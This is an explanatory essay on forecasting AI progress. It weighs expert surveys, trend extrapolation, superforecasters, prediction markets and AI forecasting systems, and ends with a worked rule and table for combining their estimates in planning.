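Expert agreement is evidence for a claim to the extent that experts are more likely to agree on it if it is true than if it is false. Suppose scientists would agree on a finding 90 percent of the time if it were true but only 5 percent of the time if it were false. Their agreement then favors the finding by 18 to 1, and someone who thought it 50 percent likely should move to about 95 percent. If the corresponding figures for a forecast are 60 and 40 percent, agreement favors it by only 1.5 to 1, and the same person should move to 60 percent. These figures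 are invented, but the ratio will usually be much smaller for forecasts than for findings because forecasters can't check the result.

Climate scientists also make forecasts, and they are much less certain about those. For most of the four decades after 1979, their standard range for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide was about 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius, even though they had far better physical models than anyone has for AI progress. They publish several scenarios for the temperature in 2100 because it depends on how much people decide to emit.

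The claim that "AI research is progressing" is the closest to an established finding in the 2015 letter. Anyone can check it against benchmark results, so expert agreement adds little. Agreement would be most useful for predicting when human-level AI will arrive, because that can't be checked, but researchers disagree about the date.

### Trends, superforecasters and markets

Simple trend extrapolation was more accurate than most of the experts Tetlock studied, and it isn't affected by a forecaster's mood or career. But Sarma and colleagues point out that extrapolation assumes continuity, so it can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau. It also needs a data series that measures the right thing, and nobody knows which benchmark score would amount to general intelligence.

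Some researchers try to forecast when human-level AI will arrive by estimating how much computing power it would need, often from estimates of the brain's computing power. These forecasts have shifted as much as those from surveys. According to Sarma and colleagues, Ajeya Cotra's model gave a median of about 2050 when she published it in 2020, while analyses with newer data give about 2030. Estimates of the brain's computing power also vary by orders of magnitude, and a modest change in such assumptions can move the forecast date by decades.

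Superforecasters have shown real skill, performing just as well from one year to the next in the IARPA tournament, which lucky guessers would not have done. But most questions in such tournaments are resolved within months, and *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) calls superforecasters an imperfect fit for long-term questions. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* questions whether generalists clearly beat specialists even on short-term questions, and suggests that technical knowledge may matter more than general forecasting skill in machine learning. Superforecasters have underestimated AI progress, which is consistent with that suggestion.

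Prediction markets let people bet on events, so the price of a contract can be read as a probability. These markets and similar platforms have a good record overall. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts, in which events happened roughly as often as the forecasts implied, although the forecasts had consistent errors in some highly consequential areas.

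Markets are less suited to distant events because bettors have to tie up their money. Suppose a contract pays $1 if human-level AI exists in 2045, and a trader thinks the chance is 60 percent. If the trader could earn 4 percent a year elsewhere, the contract is worth about 28 cents today. Unless the market pays interest, its price will suggest a much lower probability than traders believe. Few people trade such contracts, so one rich trader could move the price.

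Metaculus avoids the problem of tied-up money because its users don't have to bet. Its median date for general AI, under a less demanding definition than most, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Forecasters who use all the available evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise next. Such a large shift in one direction suggests that Metaculus users reacted too slowly to the evidence, although an unusual run of surprises could also explain it.

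### AI systems as forecasters

By 2026 AI systems could forecast ordinary events about as well as skilled people. In July the Forecasting Research Institute reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI system and 62.8 for ordinary people. Answering 50 percent every time scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100.

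The institute had last collected superforecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so it compared answers to different questions and adjusted for difficulty. A Metaculus tournament in the summer of 2026 made a more direct comparison. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points. A team of all 274 AI systems trailed the professionals by 12 points, so pooling more forecasters doesn't help if most of the added ones are poor.

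AI systems may add little independent information when they can see what people already think. On some ForecastBench questions, entrants receive the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of the benchmark's 527 entrants did worse than that price and that none clearly beat it. The superforecasters' median forecast didn't clearly beat it either. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute hasn't established whether the top systems forecast independently or merely repeat market prices. Good Judgment has a stake in the question because it sells human forecasts, but its objection is sound.

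AI systems have also misjudged AI progress in the same way people have. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to one of those problems, Navier–Stokes. The AI systems learned from text that people wrote, so their agreement with human forecasters about AI progress is weak confirmation.

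### A rule for combining them

A sensible rule is to treat each method as one source, however many people contributed to it. Suppose a survey and a trend model are each typically off by 10 years, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging the two reduces the typical error to about 8.7 years. If the survey's error is mostly shared among its respondents, surveying ten times as many people would hardly reduce it.

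When a question has a measured trend, the forecaster should project it at both its long-run and recent rates, average the two projections, and then average that result with the other sources. Suppose the long-run rate implies a 30 percent chance that AI will pass some test by the end of 2028, and the recent rate implies 70 percent. Their average, 50 percent, counts as one source. If an expert panel says 35 percent and superforecasters say 25, the average of the three is about 37 percent. Both groups have tended to underestimate AI's abilities, so a forecaster could reasonably raise that somewhat. The forecaster should also report the full range of 25 to 70 percent, because a large number of respondents doesn't justify narrowing it.

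Equal weights are only a starting point, because the sources suit different questions.

| Question | Where to start | What expert agreement adds |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark score next year | The recent and long-run trends | Warnings that a test is faulty or nearly saturated |
| Whether a new method will work within two years | Researchers who work on it | A good deal, less a discount for company interest |
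| Jobs and output in five years | Past rates of change | Economists' reasons to expect a departure from them |
| The date of human-level AI | Several scenarios | Evidence that neither early nor late dates can be ruled out |

For the last kind of question, Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing for a range of futures and deciding in advance what would change the plan, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own. Planners often don't need a precise probability. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $20 million loss, it is worth taking whenever the chance of that loss is above 5 percent. A planner whose sources give estimates from 25 to 70 percent can therefore act without deciding which is right.
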